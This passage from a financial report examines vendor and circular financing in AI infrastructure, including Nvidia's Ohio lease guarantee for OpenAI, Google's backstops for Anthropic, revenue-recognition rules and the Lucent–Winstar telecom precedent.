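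The landlord ends up with $10 billion either way, so its lenders can worry less about OpenAI. Nvidia's loss depends mostly on what someone else would pay for the site. Nvidia argues that a cloud company or another lab could take over the space because many kinds of customer use its chips. That is plausible if OpenAI fails because it loses customers to a rival, which would then need more computing, but less so if overall demand for AI falls short. The argument is also untested, because nobody has had to find a new tenant for an AI campus of several gigawatts.

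OpenAI's duty to reimburse Nvidia protects Nvidia if OpenAI chooses not to pay its rent, but hardly at all if OpenAI cannot pay. Without the duty, a solvent OpenAI that no longer wanted the Ohio site could stop paying and leave Nvidia to cover the shortfall, whereas with it OpenAI would gain little by doing so. State of AI is sceptical of the duty because it arises only when OpenAI has already failed to pay. This goes a little too far, because a company can miss payments without being insolvent.

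Nvidia's maximum loss falls as OpenAI pays rent. Each guarantee lasts at most 20 years and ends sooner if OpenAI terminates the lease under its terms or obtains a satisfactory credit rating. The rating condition shows that the guarantee mainly substitutes for a credit rating that OpenAI does not have.

In return, the site will use only Nvidia's equipment, with limited exceptions that Nvidia has not described. Nvidia estimates that each generation of its systems there would bring in $150 billion to $200 billion of revenue, and it expects to replace the systems several times over the 20 years. The $105 billion cap is about half to 70% of the estimated sales from one generation. The guarantee covers the land, the power supply and the building shells, so OpenAI still has to find the money for the chips.

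The money that the landlord borrows with the guarantee's backing pays for construction and power, and none of it goes directly to Nvidia. So although the guarantee may make the chip sales possible, the $105 billion is not the same kind of investment as the cash Nvidia has put into its customers, and the two can't be added together.

Nvidia gave the guarantee because labs' long-term credit has not kept up with their growth. The guarantee is vendor financing in this report's sense, since Nvidia is lending its own credit to help a customer house the chips it sells. It is also circular financing, because Nvidia owns shares in OpenAI. Nvidia denies this in its post, writing "No. OpenAI will pay the lease," but the arrangement is circular even if OpenAI pays all its rent on time. Nvidia also agreed to invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy, the landlord.

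The deal was smaller than investors had expected. Hong (2026), in *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower*, compares the cap with the roughly $250 billion that Nvidia had reportedly been considering in July. Most of the difference arises because the guarantee covers less of the campus. If the July figure was for all 8 gigawatts, it came to about $31 billion per gigawatt, compared with about $25 billion in the signed deal. Nvidia alone decides whether to support the rest of the campus. Doing so at the signed rate would add about $93 billion, so its guarantees in Ohio may still reach close to $200 billion.

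### Nscale, Anthropic and the guarantors

Nvidia's earlier guarantees were much smaller. One supports a data centre in Texas that Nscale, a British neocloud, rents to house Nvidia's chips. As payment for these guarantees, Nvidia took warrants from the company it was supporting, which become valuable if the neocloud prospers. If it fails, Nvidia has to pay the rent and the warrants are worthless. The Ohio filing mentions no warrants, and Nvidia's main reward there is the exclusive right to supply the site.

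The first of these guarantees, which Nvidia disclosed in its report for the quarter to October 2025, was capped at $860 million. By April 2026 Nvidia's maximum exposure on all its lease guarantees was $3.5 billion, about a fifth of which ($712 million) was covered by cash held in escrow as security. State of AI quotes Joseph Moore, a Morgan Stanley analyst, telling clients in August that Nvidia's direct credit exposure was mostly to "a couple of smaller neoclouds". Six days later, the Ohio guarantee raised Nvidia's maximum exposure about thirtyfold.

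Google has used guarantees to secure sites for Anthropic. In December 2025, Hut 8, a bitcoin miner that had moved into data centres, leased a site in Louisiana to Fluidstack, a neocloud, in a 15-year deal worth $7 billion. Fluidstack is to run the site for Anthropic, and Google agreed to cover the rent if Fluidstack does not pay. Like Nvidia in Ohio, Google has two interests in the company that will use the building, since it owns shares in Anthropic and sells it computing. But Google would be better placed if it had to pay, because its large cloud business could use the space. Nvidia has no cloud business of that size and would have to find another tenant.

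The landlord can also compensate Google. When Google backed $3.2 billion of Fluidstack's obligations in New York State to TeraWulf, another bitcoin miner, it received warrants for about 14% of TeraWulf. A search for deals in which the supplier owns part of its customer would miss this one, because TeraWulf is the landlord.

The Next Web reports a further Google arrangement for Anthropic in July 2026. The total is hard to determine from Alphabet's accounts, which include $43.8 billion of "credit backstops" for data-centre entities in mid-2026. That description does not link the backstops to Anthropic, and some may support other tenants.

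### The Federal Reserve's $3 trillion

In its *Financial Stability Report* of November 2026, the Federal Reserve tried to measure the total commitments of Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. Lichtenberg reports that the Fed found more than $1 trillion of signed leases that had not begun, and more than $2 trillion of take-or-pay contracts and residual value guarantees. The same companies had roughly $800 billion of ordinary debt on their balance sheets.

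The Fed warns that the amounts in its $3 trillion total are "not directly comparable" with debt, because it added up payments due over decades at face value. A lease that costs $5 billion a year for 20 years adds $100 billion to the total, though a company earning 6% interest could cover it by setting aside about $57 billion today. The total also includes the most that each company could owe under its guarantees, however unlikely it is to owe that much. Some buildings count twice. For Meta's campus in Louisiana, the total can include both the rent and the guarantee of what the buildings will be worth at the end of the lease. Meta could owe both, but both depend on the same campus.

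Reading the total as $3 trillion of support for weaker companies would be just as wrong. The Fed did not publish the parts of this total, but *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) rebuilt it from the seven companies' filings for the period ending nearest to 30 June 2026.

| Type of obligation | Amount | Largest company |
|---|---|---|
| Leases not yet begun | $1.14 trillion | Microsoft, $329 billion |
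| Purchase and supply contracts | $1.93 trillion | Alphabet, $707 billion |
| Guarantees for other companies, at their caps | $115 billion | Alphabet, $51 billion |
| Total | $3.18 trillion | |

On this count, guarantees are $115 billion, or about 4% of the total. Including the Ohio deal, which Nvidia signed seven weeks after the end of June, raises them to $220 billion, or about 7%. If Alphabet's $43.8 billion of credit backstops don't count as guarantees, the share before the Ohio deal falls to about 2.3%.

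The rebuild's total is close to the Fed's, so it is a credible guide to the proportions, but it is one firm's reading of the filings. Its figure for leases is higher than the Fed's, and its figure for contracts and guarantees combined is about $25 billion lower. The Fed has not said exactly which contracts it counted. The categories also mix different kinds of commitment. Alphabet's $707 billion includes energy and content as well as supplies for data centres. Nvidia's $279 billion of purchase commitments goes largely to its own suppliers, so it mostly reflects how many chips Nvidia expects to sell and is little evidence of whether its customers can afford them. Even the guarantees are not all vendor financing, since Meta's $28 billion supports buildings that Meta itself will use.

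Even if the share of guarantees is low, big companies may still give the rest of the industry substantial support through leases. When Microsoft signs a long lease, the developer can borrow against it, just as SB Energy can borrow against Nvidia's guarantee. Both arrangements create the link between strong companies and weak borrowers that is the Fed's main concern. However, Microsoft gets a data centre for its money and will normally pay the whole rent, while Nvidia expects to pay nothing on its Ohio guarantee and would have to pay only if its customer could not.

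The guarantees matter more than their 4% share when judging whether AI revenue reflects real demand. Most leases show what a profitable company is willing to spend on its own account. A guarantee shows that lenders wanted more than the customer's own promise, so at least some of that customer's purchases depend on the supplier. The guarantee's cap does not measure how many, because the customer may be able to pay for everything itself.

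### Anthropic's commitments

The Fed's count excludes AI labs, although much of the capacity the seven companies are leasing and equipping is for the labs. In a securities filing of 2 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. The AWS and Azure contracts described earlier make up only a little over $130 billion of that.

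Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or $68 billion at an annual rate. If its commitments were spread evenly over ten years, the length of its AWS contract, they would cost about $90 billion a year, before staff and other expenses. The real schedule probably starts lower and rises as data centres open. Either way, Anthropic is counting on much higher revenue than it has now, or on investors to make up the difference. Amazon and Google are among its largest investors and its largest suppliers.

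The $895 billion cannot simply be added to the Fed's $3 trillion, because the two totals overlap. If Microsoft leases a data centre to serve Anthropic, the Fed's total includes the rent and Anthropic's total includes its payments to Microsoft. Hut 8's site in Louisiana could also appear in both, because the Fed's total could include Google's guarantee and Anthropic's could include whatever it has agreed to pay for the computing. Neither total includes the rent that Fluidstack owes, because Fluidstack is not one of the Fed's seven companies.

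## How the sales are recorded

A supplier records a chip sale in its main accounts as soon as the customer takes delivery, while guarantees and future leases can stay out of them for years. The sale looks the same whether the customer paid with its own money or the supplier's. To tell which, an investor has to look at the supplier's cash, its shareholdings and the notes to its accounts, and even those leave out a good deal.

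### A $10 billion investment that comes back

Suppose a chip designer buys $10 billion of new shares in a lab at a fair price, and the lab spends all the money on the designer's chips. The chips cost the designer $2.5 billion to make, so its gross margin is 75%, close to Nvidia's. For simplicity, the lab buys directly from the designer and nobody pays tax. The table compares this with an ordinary sale, in which the lab pays with money it earned from its own customers.

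| | Lab pays with its own money | Designer first buys $10 billion of the lab's shares |
|---|---|---|
| Designer's revenue | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Gross profit | $7.5 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Change in the designer's cash | Up $7.5 billion | Down $2.5 billion |
| Shares held in the lab | None | $10 billion |

Revenue and gross profit are identical in the two cases, so neither figure contains any information about who funded the sale.

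Investors who suspect weak sales often compare a company's profit with the cash from its operations, because a seller whose customers do not pay reports profit without cash. That check does not work here because companies report cash from operations separately from cash spent on investments. The designer reports $7.5 billion of operating cash in both cases and lists the $10 billion share purchase under investing. In the six months to 26 July 2026, Nvidia (2026) reported $74.4 billion of cash from operations and, further down the same statement, $42.4 billion spent on shares. Trade credit is easier to spot because it lowers operating cash. Customers' unpaid bills grew by $24.6 billion in those six months, which reduced Nvidia's operating cash by the same amount.

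If the lab then fails and its shares become worthless, the designer reports a $10 billion loss on its investment, below operating profit and usually in a later year than the sale. Over the two years it has made $7.5 billion on the chips and lost $10 billion on the shares, a net loss of $2.5 billion, equal to the cash it spent making the chips. The $10 billion of revenue stays in the earlier year's accounts because the lab paid for the chips.

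The designer therefore risked $2.5 billion of cash on a deal with a headline value of $10 billion. At Nvidia's recent tax rate of 16.5%, it would also owe about $1.2 billion on its gross profit, which it might not recover when the shares failed. The $2.5 billion figure assumes that the designer had chips to spare. If another customer would have paid $10 billion in cash for them, the failed deal cost the designer the full $10 billion, because it lost $2.5 billion instead of gaining $7.5 billion.

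The designer's cash at risk also depends on who else is involved. If the lab rents computing from a cloud company that spends only half of the money on chips, the designer gets back $5 billion, spends $1.25 billion making the chips and is $6.25 billion short. Borrowing by the customer reduces the designer's risk. If the designer invests its $10 billion in a neocloud that borrows another $30 billion and spends everything on chips, the designer receives $40 billion for chips that cost $10 billion to make. It is then $20 billion ahead in cash even if its shares in the neocloud become worthless, and the lenders bear most of the loss.

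*Is there an AI bubble?* (Francis, 2026) quotes Huang making an argument of this kind in September 2026. He said Nvidia's investments are not circular, because Nvidia puts "a little bit of money in, and a lot of money comes back". That is a good reply to the worry that Nvidia is losing money on its deals, but a weaker one to the worry about demand, since the neocloud in the example could not have borrowed $30 billion without the designer's $10 billion.

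### What American rules require before a sale counts

American companies record sales under an accounting standard called ASC 606. It determines whether a lab reports the full price of sales made through a cloud partner or only its own share. Three of its requirements matter most for circular deals.

According to *Determine the Transaction Price*, a guide from the accounting firm Deloitte, a seller has a contract to record only if the seller will probably collect substantially all of what it is due. Accountants usually read "probable" in this rule as a chance of about 75% to 80%. A loss-making lab might struggle to meet this test, but a lab with $10 billion of the designer's money in the bank meets it easily. The investment therefore funds the purchase and helps it qualify as a sale.

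If the supplier lets the customer pay later instead, part of the price is interest, which the supplier must record separately, using an interest rate that reflects the customer's credit. Suppose a lab that would pay 12% on a loan agrees to pay $10 billion in two years for chips it receives today. The supplier records about $8 billion of revenue and earns the other $2 billion as interest. The rules let a supplier skip this step if the customer will pay within a year. Nvidia has given some customers with investment-grade credit between 90 days and one year to pay, so it can record those sales at the full price.

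The contract must also have commercial substance, meaning that the seller expects it to change the risk, timing or amount of its future cash flows. A deal in which two companies pay each other the same sum for the same service on the same day would fail this test. In the $10 billion example, the designer gives up chips and ends up with shares that could be worth nothing or several times what it paid, so the deal passes. According to the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, the standard also excludes exchanges without money between companies in the same business that help them serve their customers. Two cloud companies that trade spare capacity in different regions would normally record no revenue from the trade.

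A deal in which real chips change hands easily meets the requirement of commercial substance. That requirement does not depend on whether the customer would have bought the chips without the supplier's money, which someone measuring demand would want to know.

The third requirement covers money that flows from the seller to the customer, and it matters most in circular deals. A seller must subtract such payments from its revenue unless it gets a distinct good or service in return. To test whether something is distinct, RevenueHub's *Consideration Payable to a Customer*, from a reference site for accountants, suggests asking whether the seller could have got the same benefit from someone who does not buy its products. A food company that pays a supermarket for shelf space could not, because the space is useless unless the supermarket stocks its food, so the payment is a discount. When the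 seller gets something distinct, it treats the payment as an ordinary purchase up to fair value and subtracts any excess from revenue, according to Deloitte's *Consideration Payable to a Customer*. If the seller cannot reasonably estimate the fair value, it must subtract the whole payment.

The same comparison with fair value applies when a supplier buys shares in a customer, even though shares are financial instruments with their own accounting rules. Putting the investment and the sale in separate documents does not avoid this comparison, because accountants have to consider contracts together if the companies negotiated them as a package.

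| What the designer gives the lab | Revenue | Gross profit | Shares held | Total result if the lab fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $10 billion | $7.5 billion | None | Gain of $7.5 billion |
| $10 billion for shares worth $10 billion | $10 billion | $7.5 billion | $10 billion | Loss of $2.5 billion |
| $10 billion for shares worth $6 billion | $6 billion | $3.5 billion | $6 billion | Loss of $2.5 billion |
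| A gift of $10 billion | None | Loss of $2.5 billion | None | Loss of $2.5 billion |

In the last three rows, the designer pays out the same cash and loses the same amount if the lab fails, but its revenue ranges from zero to $10 billion. The revenue differs only because the designer and its auditors value the lab's shares differently in each row.

The share price of a listed company is public. For a private lab, the best evidence of what the shares are worth is the price other investors pay in the same funding round, and it is most convincing when those investors sell nothing to the lab. The round in which Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI gave mixed evidence, because Amazon also invested and OpenAI agreed in the same deal to spend another $100 billion on Amazon's cloud. Amazon still had a reason not to overpay for the shares, but it was also getting cloud sales.

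### Warrants, capacity promises and guarantees

Filings Digest (2026) quotes the terms of AMD's one-cent warrants for OpenAI and Meta from AMD's accounts. Unlike a share purchase, AMD has to treat these warrants as a discount, because it gets only chip orders in exchange and no separate good or service. FASB (2025), the board that writes American accounting rules, requires a seller to subtract from revenue the value of warrants that vest as a customer buys agreed volumes.

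The deduction is based on the warrant's value when AMD granted it and does not grow if AMD's share price later rises, so the recorded discount can be much smaller than the real one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI's full order comes to $100 billion and that the warrant was worth $12 billion when granted, which allows for the chance that AMD's shares would miss their price targets. AMD would record $88 billion of revenue over the life of the deal. If every tranche vested and the shares reached $600, AMD's revenue would still be $88 billion, but OpenAI's holding would be worth $96 billion, nearly the price of the whole order. This is an extreme case, since OpenAI would have to pay for most of the chips before the last shares vested, but it shows that revenue can still include some of AMD's support after the warrant is deducted.

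Nvidia's purchases of computing from neoclouds are harder to classify. In principle Nvidia could rent the same computing from a company that buys nothing from it, so rent at the market price is an ordinary expense and does not reduce its chip revenue. If the rent were above the market price, part of it would be a refund on the chips. As of 26 July 2026, Nvidia had committed to pay $29 billion for computing to support its own research, and up to another $36 billion under agreements with AI clouds, which typically last six years. Under these agreements, the cloud buys Nvidia's chips and Nvidia commits to rent capacity, but the cloud can stop supplying Nvidia and sell the capacity to someone else at a better rate. In some cases Nvidia then gets part of the revenue from that sale.

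As with its promise to CoreWeave, Nvidia would be left with the capacity if demand were weak. It would record its payments as a cost, and the revenue from the original chip sale would not change.

A supplier that promises to buy its chips back may not be able to record an ordinary sale. Deloitte notes that a company with an obligation or right to repurchase what it sold has to check how that affects the transaction. If the customer must sell the chips back for less than it paid, it has in effect rented them, so the supplier should spread its income over the rental period instead of recording it all at the start.

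Guarantees have a smaller effect on revenue. They fall outside ASC 606, and a supplier that gives one as part of a sale subtracts its fair value from the price and records the rest as revenue. That fair value is close to zero while the customer is financially healthy. It may be a reasonable price for the guarantee at the time of the sale, but it does not reflect how much the sale depended on the guarantee. If the customer could not have opened its data centre without the guarantee, the whole sale depended on it, even though it barely changed the supplier's revenue.

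### Gains on customers' shares

When a supplier's shares in a customer rise in value, the supplier's profit rises but its revenue does not. The gain appears under "other income", along with interest. In the $10 billion example, suppose the lab's next funding round values it 60% higher. The designer's stake in the lab is now worth $16 billion, and the designer records a $6 billion gain. It has now reported $13.5 billion of profit from the lab, while its cash is $2.5 billion lower than when it started.

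Companies revalue listed shares at market prices every quarter. Nvidia keeps most of its shares in private companies at cost, less any write-downs, until a comparable transaction provides a new price. A customer's funding round can therefore raise Nvidia's profit, and Nvidia may be one of the investors who set the price. Nvidia's holdings came to $99 billion on 26 July 2026, with about $48 billion each in listed and private companies and about $3 billion in firms that finance infrastructure. Francis labels the whole amount "stakes in its customers", but Nvidia also invests in its suppliers.

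The gains were large in the first half of 2026 and then shrank.

| Nvidia's quarter ending | Revenue | Operating income | Net gains on shares | Net income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | $81.6 billion | $53.5 billion | $15.9 billion | $58.3 billion |
| July 2026 | $96.2 billion | $63.7 billion | $7.8 billion | $59.7 billion |
| October 2026 | $115.8 billion | $77.5 billion | $1.8 billion | $65.3 billion |

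In the quarter to April, gains on shares made up 23% of Nvidia's profit before tax. Revenue and operating income each grew by almost a fifth in the following quarter, but net income grew by only 2% because the gains had halved. Someone who judged demand for chips by net income would have concluded that growth had nearly stopped. Net income also understated growth in the quarter to October, when it rose 9% from the previous quarter and operating income rose 22%.

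Amazon and Alphabet record gains in the same part of their accounts. Amazon's profit for the third quarter of 2025 included $9.5 billion of pre-tax gains on Anthropic. Alphabet reported about $10.7 billion of net gains on shares for that quarter but did not give a figure for Anthropic. Amazon's gains are uneven, partly because it invested through notes that convert into shares, and it excludes changes in the notes' value from profit until they convert. Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in September 2025 and, according to Francis, at $965 billion in May 2026, so gains are probably much larger in 2026 than in 2025.

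These gains do not directly inflate cloud revenue, and operating income excludes them. They matter for demand because a higher valuation lets a lab raise the same money by selling fewer shares, which makes it easier to pay for the next contract.

### What suppliers must disclose

An American company has to report when a single customer provides 10% or more of its revenue, but it does not have to name the customer. Nvidia reported that one customer provided 16% of its revenue in the quarter to July 2026. Five customers accounted for 70% of the money its customers owed it.

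These are "direct customers", the companies that buy from Nvidia itself, and many of them build servers or distribute chips for others. A lab that rents Nvidia's chips from a cloud company that bought them from a server maker would not appear in the figure. Nvidia's revenue figures by country have the same limitation, because Nvidia classifies sales by where the direct customer has its headquarters. On that basis, Taiwan accounted for $27 billion, or 28%, of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter, although Nvidia cautions that the end customer may be somewhere else.

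Companies must also describe significant dealings with related parties, such as major owners, executives and companies they can strongly influence. A small stake in a customer does not make it a related party. Accountants generally presume significant influence from about 20% of the voting shares. Nvidia's $30 billion would be about 3.5% of OpenAI at the $852 billion valuation that Francis gives, well below that threshold. Nvidia's accounts for the July quarter contain no note on related parties.

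The rules are stricter for guarantees, since a company must disclose the most it might have to pay even if it thinks payment is unlikely. Nvidia has therefore disclosed that its guarantees could cost it up to $108.5 billion. It also lists commitments that resemble guarantees, including $20 billion of future rent on data centres that it has leased and expects to pass on to other companies. If it cannot find another company to take over a lease, it will have to pay the rent itself.

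Nvidia reported in its *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report for the year to January 2026, that it invested $17.5 billion in private companies and infrastructure funds. These included AI model makers that buy its products directly or through cloud companies. Nvidia did not report how much those model makers bought.

To calculate a supplier-funded share, an outsider would need to know that amount for each customer and what the customer could have paid without the investment, which even the supplier may not know for certain. Published accounts include total share purchases and total revenue, but outsiders cannot match one to the other. Huang may well be right that Nvidia gets back much more than it puts in, but only Nvidia has the figures to show it, and much of what it gets back could still depend on its support.

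### Round-tripping

Round-tripping is fraud because the companies report revenue from transactions without real substance. The $10 billion deal would be a round trip if the chips never left the designer's warehouse, or if a secret side agreement let the lab return them for a refund. The designer would have transferred nothing of value, so its $10 billion of revenue would be false. American regulators brought such cases after the telecom boom.

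A circular deal is legal if the supplier delivers the goods, values the shares honestly and tells investors what the rules require. Public announcements help, since the frauds are often secret, but an announced deal can still contain false accounting. Inflated prices are probably a greater danger than sales of chips that don't exist. If a supplier paid $10 billion for shares in a lab that were worth $6 billion, and the lab paid $10 billion for chips that normally sell for $6 billion, both companies could show a signed contract and a completed payment. The supplier's correct revenue would be $6 billion. An auditor would have to notice that both prices were too high, which is hard because neither a private lab's shares nor a custom order of chips has an obvious market price.

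Real revenue can also mislead investors if a company misdescribes where it came from. In 2022 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator, fined Nvidia $5.5 million for failing to disclose how much cryptocurrency miners had contributed to growth in its sales of gaming chips. Nvidia had sold the chips and received the money, but the SEC objected that investors could not tell how much of the growth came from a volatile group of buyers. Shareholders are suing over similar claims about 2017 and 2018, and a court certified the case as a class action in March 2026. Nvidia has not set aside money for the case because it considers a loss possible but not probable. By the same reasoning, a supplier could mislead investors if it presented sales as independent demand while knowing that it had financed them.

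In November 2026, American newspapers reported that the SEC was investigating Nvidia's accounting. *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that the inquiry is at an early stage and could end without charges. The press has linked questions about Nvidia's disclosures to its dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American authorities investigated over suspected shipments of restricted chips to China. It has also noted that Singapore disappeared from Nvidia's published sales breakdown when the company began classifying sales by customers' headquarters. Reuters could not determine which accounting issues the SEC was examining (Ma 2026, *Nvidia plunges 14% amid SEC probe*), so there is no public evidence that the inquiry concerns Nvidia's financing of its customers.

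## Vendor financing in the telecom boom

Between 1996 and 2001, makers of telephone and internet equipment lent billions of dollars to new carriers, the companies that run networks and sell calls and data services. The carriers spent much of the money on the lenders' equipment. Many of the carriers then failed, and the equipment makers lost both the loans and the customers. Bankruptcy courts and regulators later examined some of these deals, so outsiders can study them in far more detail than any current deal between AI companies.

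### New carriers with little revenue

Until the 1990s, most Americans could buy local telephone service from only one company. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required these local monopolies to connect their networks to those of new competitors and to lease parts of their networks to them. Hundreds of new carriers entered the market, but the monopolies were slow to cooperate. In its letter to shareholders for 2000, AT&T complained that they were still not opening up as the Act required. AT&T was not neutral, since it wanted to compete with them, but new carriers had the same complaint, and many decided to build their own networks.

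A carrier has to pay for cables, switches and antennas before it can sign up its first customer. In the late 1990s, investors were eager to fund this, and many bought high-yield or "junk" bonds, which pay more interest because the borrower is more likely to default. Some borrowers had almost no business yet. Jato, a company that planned to sell fast internet lines, had $44,000 of revenue and more than $7 million of losses in 1999, according to eWeek's *Defaults Still Haunt Lucent*. It also had a $50 million credit line from Lucent.

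Lucent, which AT&T spun off in 1996, was the world's largest maker of telecom equipment, with revenue of $38.3 billion in 1999 (Lazonick and March, in *The Rise and Demise of Lucent Technologies*). It competed with Nortel of Canada, Alcatel of France and Cisco, and carriers could use that competition to get better terms. Lucent told investors in its annual filing for 2001 that some customers would not let a supplier bid unless it arranged long-term financing.

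The supplier usually opened a credit line for the carrier and delivered equipment, and the carrier paid the invoice by drawing on the line. The supplier then recorded a sale and a loan, although it had received no money from anyone else. It hoped to get its cash within a year or two by selling the loan to a bank or having the carrier refinance with another lender.

Lucent could record a sale it had financed only if it was reasonably sure of being paid, which it judged partly by whether it could sell the loan. Its revenue therefore depended on conditions in the credit market. While banks were willing to buy loans to young carriers, Lucent could count a sale to one as revenue even if the carrier had no prospect of paying from its own income.

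Some people inside Lucent were uneasy early on about the company's loans to customers. Leslie Rogers, who ran customer finance for North America, told a conference in 1998 that, "much to the shock of my sales team", Lucent expected its loans to be repaid (RCR Wireless' *Vendors Under Constraints to Fund Carriers*).

### Lucent and Winstar

Winstar sold telephone and internet service to businesses through radio antennas on the roofs of their buildings. In October 1998, Lucent gave it a $2 billion credit line, secured by almost all of Winstar's assets. Winstar agreed to buy at least 65% of its equipment and services from Lucent in the first year and 70% after that, according to an appeal court's opinion on the bankruptcy, *In re Winstar Communications, Inc* (Sloviter, 2009). If Lucent could not supply something Winstar needed, Lucent had to lend it the money to buy it elsewhere.

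Lucent was also supposed to build the network but was never able to, so a Winstar subsidiary did the work as Lucent's subcontractor. The subsidiary billed Lucent, Lucent billed Winstar for the same amount, Winstar paid with money borrowed from Lucent, and Lucent passed the payment on to the subsidiary. Lucent paid the subsidiary about $325 million in this way between January 1999 and October 2000, according to the bankruptcy judge's trial ruling in *Shubert v. Lucent Technologies Inc. (In Re Winstar Communications, Inc.)* (Rosenthal, 2005).

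Lucent could not count these payments as revenue because it did not control the work closely enough. But Winstar, its customer, could treat its own staff's work as part of the cost of a new network and spread that cost over many years. Lucent's money therefore made Winstar look more profitable, which made it easier for Winstar to borrow from others.

In May 2000, the arrangement seemed to have succeeded. A group of banks lent Winstar $1.15 billion, and Winstar used this and other funds to repay the roughly $1.2 billion it owed Lucent. By then Winstar had also raised almost $1 billion by selling shares and $1.6 billion by selling bonds. Lucent had made its sales and passed the risk to outside lenders. Their willingness to lend could easily look like independent confidence in Winstar, though Lucent had financed much of the network that secured their loans.

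On the day Winstar repaid the first loan, Lucent opened a second $2 billion credit line, under which Winstar could owe up to $1 billion at a time. The second line had weaker security than the first. In exchange, Lucent could demand that Winstar refinance if it owed more than $500 million, and Winstar had to pass any increase in its bank loans on to Lucent.

Lucent was under pressure to meet its sales targets that year, and Winstar depended on Lucent's credit. Rosenthal found that Winstar's purchases from Lucent were on average eight times as high in the last month of a quarter as in other months. Winstar paid for goods it did not need, and some never left Lucent's warehouse. In September 2000 alone, Lucent pushed Winstar into about $200 million of end-of-quarter deals, mostly for equipment Winstar did not need.

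The largest of these deals was Winstar's agreement to buy $135 million of software from Lucent. The companies had first discussed about $25 million, and Rosenthal found that less than $20 million of the software was of value to Winstar. Lucent made up the difference with credits and discounts, which it recorded in letters with false October dates so that they would not reduce its September revenue. Some of the credits were due to Winstar before it had to pay for the software, so Lucent was funding the purchase in advance.

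These purchases took Winstar's debt to Lucent above $500 million. Lucent could then have demanded that Winstar refinance, but that would have warned other investors that Winstar was in trouble. Lucent waited until Siemens, a German competitor, had joined the banks and lent Winstar $200 million. Winstar paid Lucent $188.2 million from this money on the day the loan arrived, after Lucent threatened to cut off further credit if it did not.

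In March 2001 Lucent refused to pay about $62 million for the subsidiary's latest work, and on 18 April Winstar filed for bankruptcy. Winstar owed Lucent more than $700 million, according to the trade publication RCR Wireless. In the year to September 2001, Lucent set aside $2.2 billion for bad debts and customer loans. About $1.3 billion of that was for three projects, including Winstar and One.Tel, an Australian carrier that also failed. Lucent did not publish the figure for Winstar alone.

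Suppose a carrier borrows $700 million from Lucent, spends 70% of it, or $490 million, on Lucent's products, and then defaults without repaying anything. *Lucent Technologies Research Report* (Redfield, 2001) put Lucent's gross margin at about 42% in 2000, so those products would have cost about $284 million to make. Lucent would have lent $700 million, received $490 million back as sales and spent $284 million on production, leaving it roughly $500 million short. As with the failed share investment in the previous section, the $490 million would stay in the earlier year's revenue.

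Rosenthal concluded that Lucent had used Winstar to inflate its revenue, though he added that Winstar had knowingly helped and had at times behaved no better. He ordered Lucent to return the $188.2 million. Lucent argued on appeal that it had only bargained hard, but the court held that the two companies had not dealt at arm's length, so Winstar's trustee could recover the money.

The Winstar case is extreme, and two judges' findings about one customer cannot establish how Lucent treated the others. But it does show how vendor financing can distort sales figures most just before a customer fails. Winstar could not refuse the software, as a healthy carrier could have, because it needed Lucent's credit to keep building.

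### Commitments and sales

Lucent was the largest lender among the equipment makers and published the most detail. The table combines Lucent's lending commitments and its guarantees of customers' debts, and compares them with its sales.

| Lucent, at 30 September | Total commitments | Share of the year's sales | Amount that customers had drawn | Share of the year's sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | $7.5 billion | 20% | $1.9 billion | 5% |
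| 2000 | $8.1 billion | 24% | $2.0 billion | 6% |
| 2001 | $5.3 billion | 25% | $3.0 billion | 14% |

Lucent sold or spun off several businesses during these years, so part of the rise in the percentages comes from lower sales. The amount customers had drawn still rose by half in 2001, while the total commitment fell. Carriers could no longer sell bonds, so they turned to the credit Lucent had already promised.

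These shares don't accurately measure how much of its revenue Lucent financed itself. A commitment could cover purchases over several years, so 24% is too high. The drawn amounts are too low because they leave out loans that customers had already repaid or that Lucent had sold. For example, Winstar had borrowed its full $1.2 billion before May 2000, but the balance no longer included it by September.

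Nortel's vendor financing commitments had fallen from $4.1 billion to $2.8 billion by the time eWeek published *Vendor Financing Backfires* in 2001. The higher figure was about 14% of Nortel's 2000 sales of roughly $30 billion. Cisco lent on a smaller scale but agreed to lend Winstar $500 million. A finance professor told eWeek that three hours with Winstar's balance sheet had convinced her the company had no chance of survival. Peterson observed in *Vendor finance*, published in the magazine Euromoney, that some of the boom's most reckless lenders were industrial companies, not banks.

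Most of this vendor financing was not circular, because Lucent lent money and did not take shares. One of the exceptions was in April 2000, when Lucent took 30% of TeraBeam, a company developing a wireless alternative to optical cable, in exchange for $450 million in cash and other assets. Lucent also became a preferred supplier to TeraBeam.

Investors could have known about the lending, because Lucent disclosed its commitments in its annual filing. In January 2001 Redfield, who was writing for people considering Lucent's shares, copied out those commitments and noted that "things look okay here". The shares had already fallen from about $84 to $13 in little over a year, and he rated them a long-term strong buy for investors who could tolerate risk. He had no way to see that the sales, the loans and the customers' ability to repay all depended on bond investors and banks being willing to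 keep lending.

### What the SEC alleged about Lucent

The SEC charged Lucent with fraud in May 2004. Lucent settled without admitting or denying the allegations and paid a $25 million penalty, which the SEC (2004) attributed to Lucent's lack of cooperation with the investigation. But Lucent conceded in the Winstar appeal that it had accounted for the software deal improperly.

According to the SEC's *Amended Complaint* (2005), Lucent improperly recorded $1.148 billion of revenue in the year to September 2000. Of this, $511 million belonged in a later quarter of the same year and $637 million did not belong in that year. The Winstar software accounted for $125 million and, because it cost almost nothing to supply, made up 26% of Lucent's pre-tax profit for the quarter.

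Much of the rest involved two distributors, Anixter and Graybar, which were supposed to buy equipment and resell it to carriers. Lucent's sales executives promised them orally that they could return whatever they did not sell, and hid these promises from Lucent's accountants. Because the distributors could return the equipment, Lucent should have waited to record revenue until a carrier bought it. In December 2000, Lucent took back $352 million of unsold stock.

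The $637 million was a little under 2% of Lucent's sales of about $34 billion. Lucent had overstated its profit by 16%, but correcting the sales figure would hardly have changed anyone's view of the demand for telecom equipment. Lucent's legal sales to carriers that could not pay without continued borrowing probably distorted that view much more. Even an investor who used only audited, fraud-free figures would have overestimated how much equipment the market could support.

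### Capacity swaps

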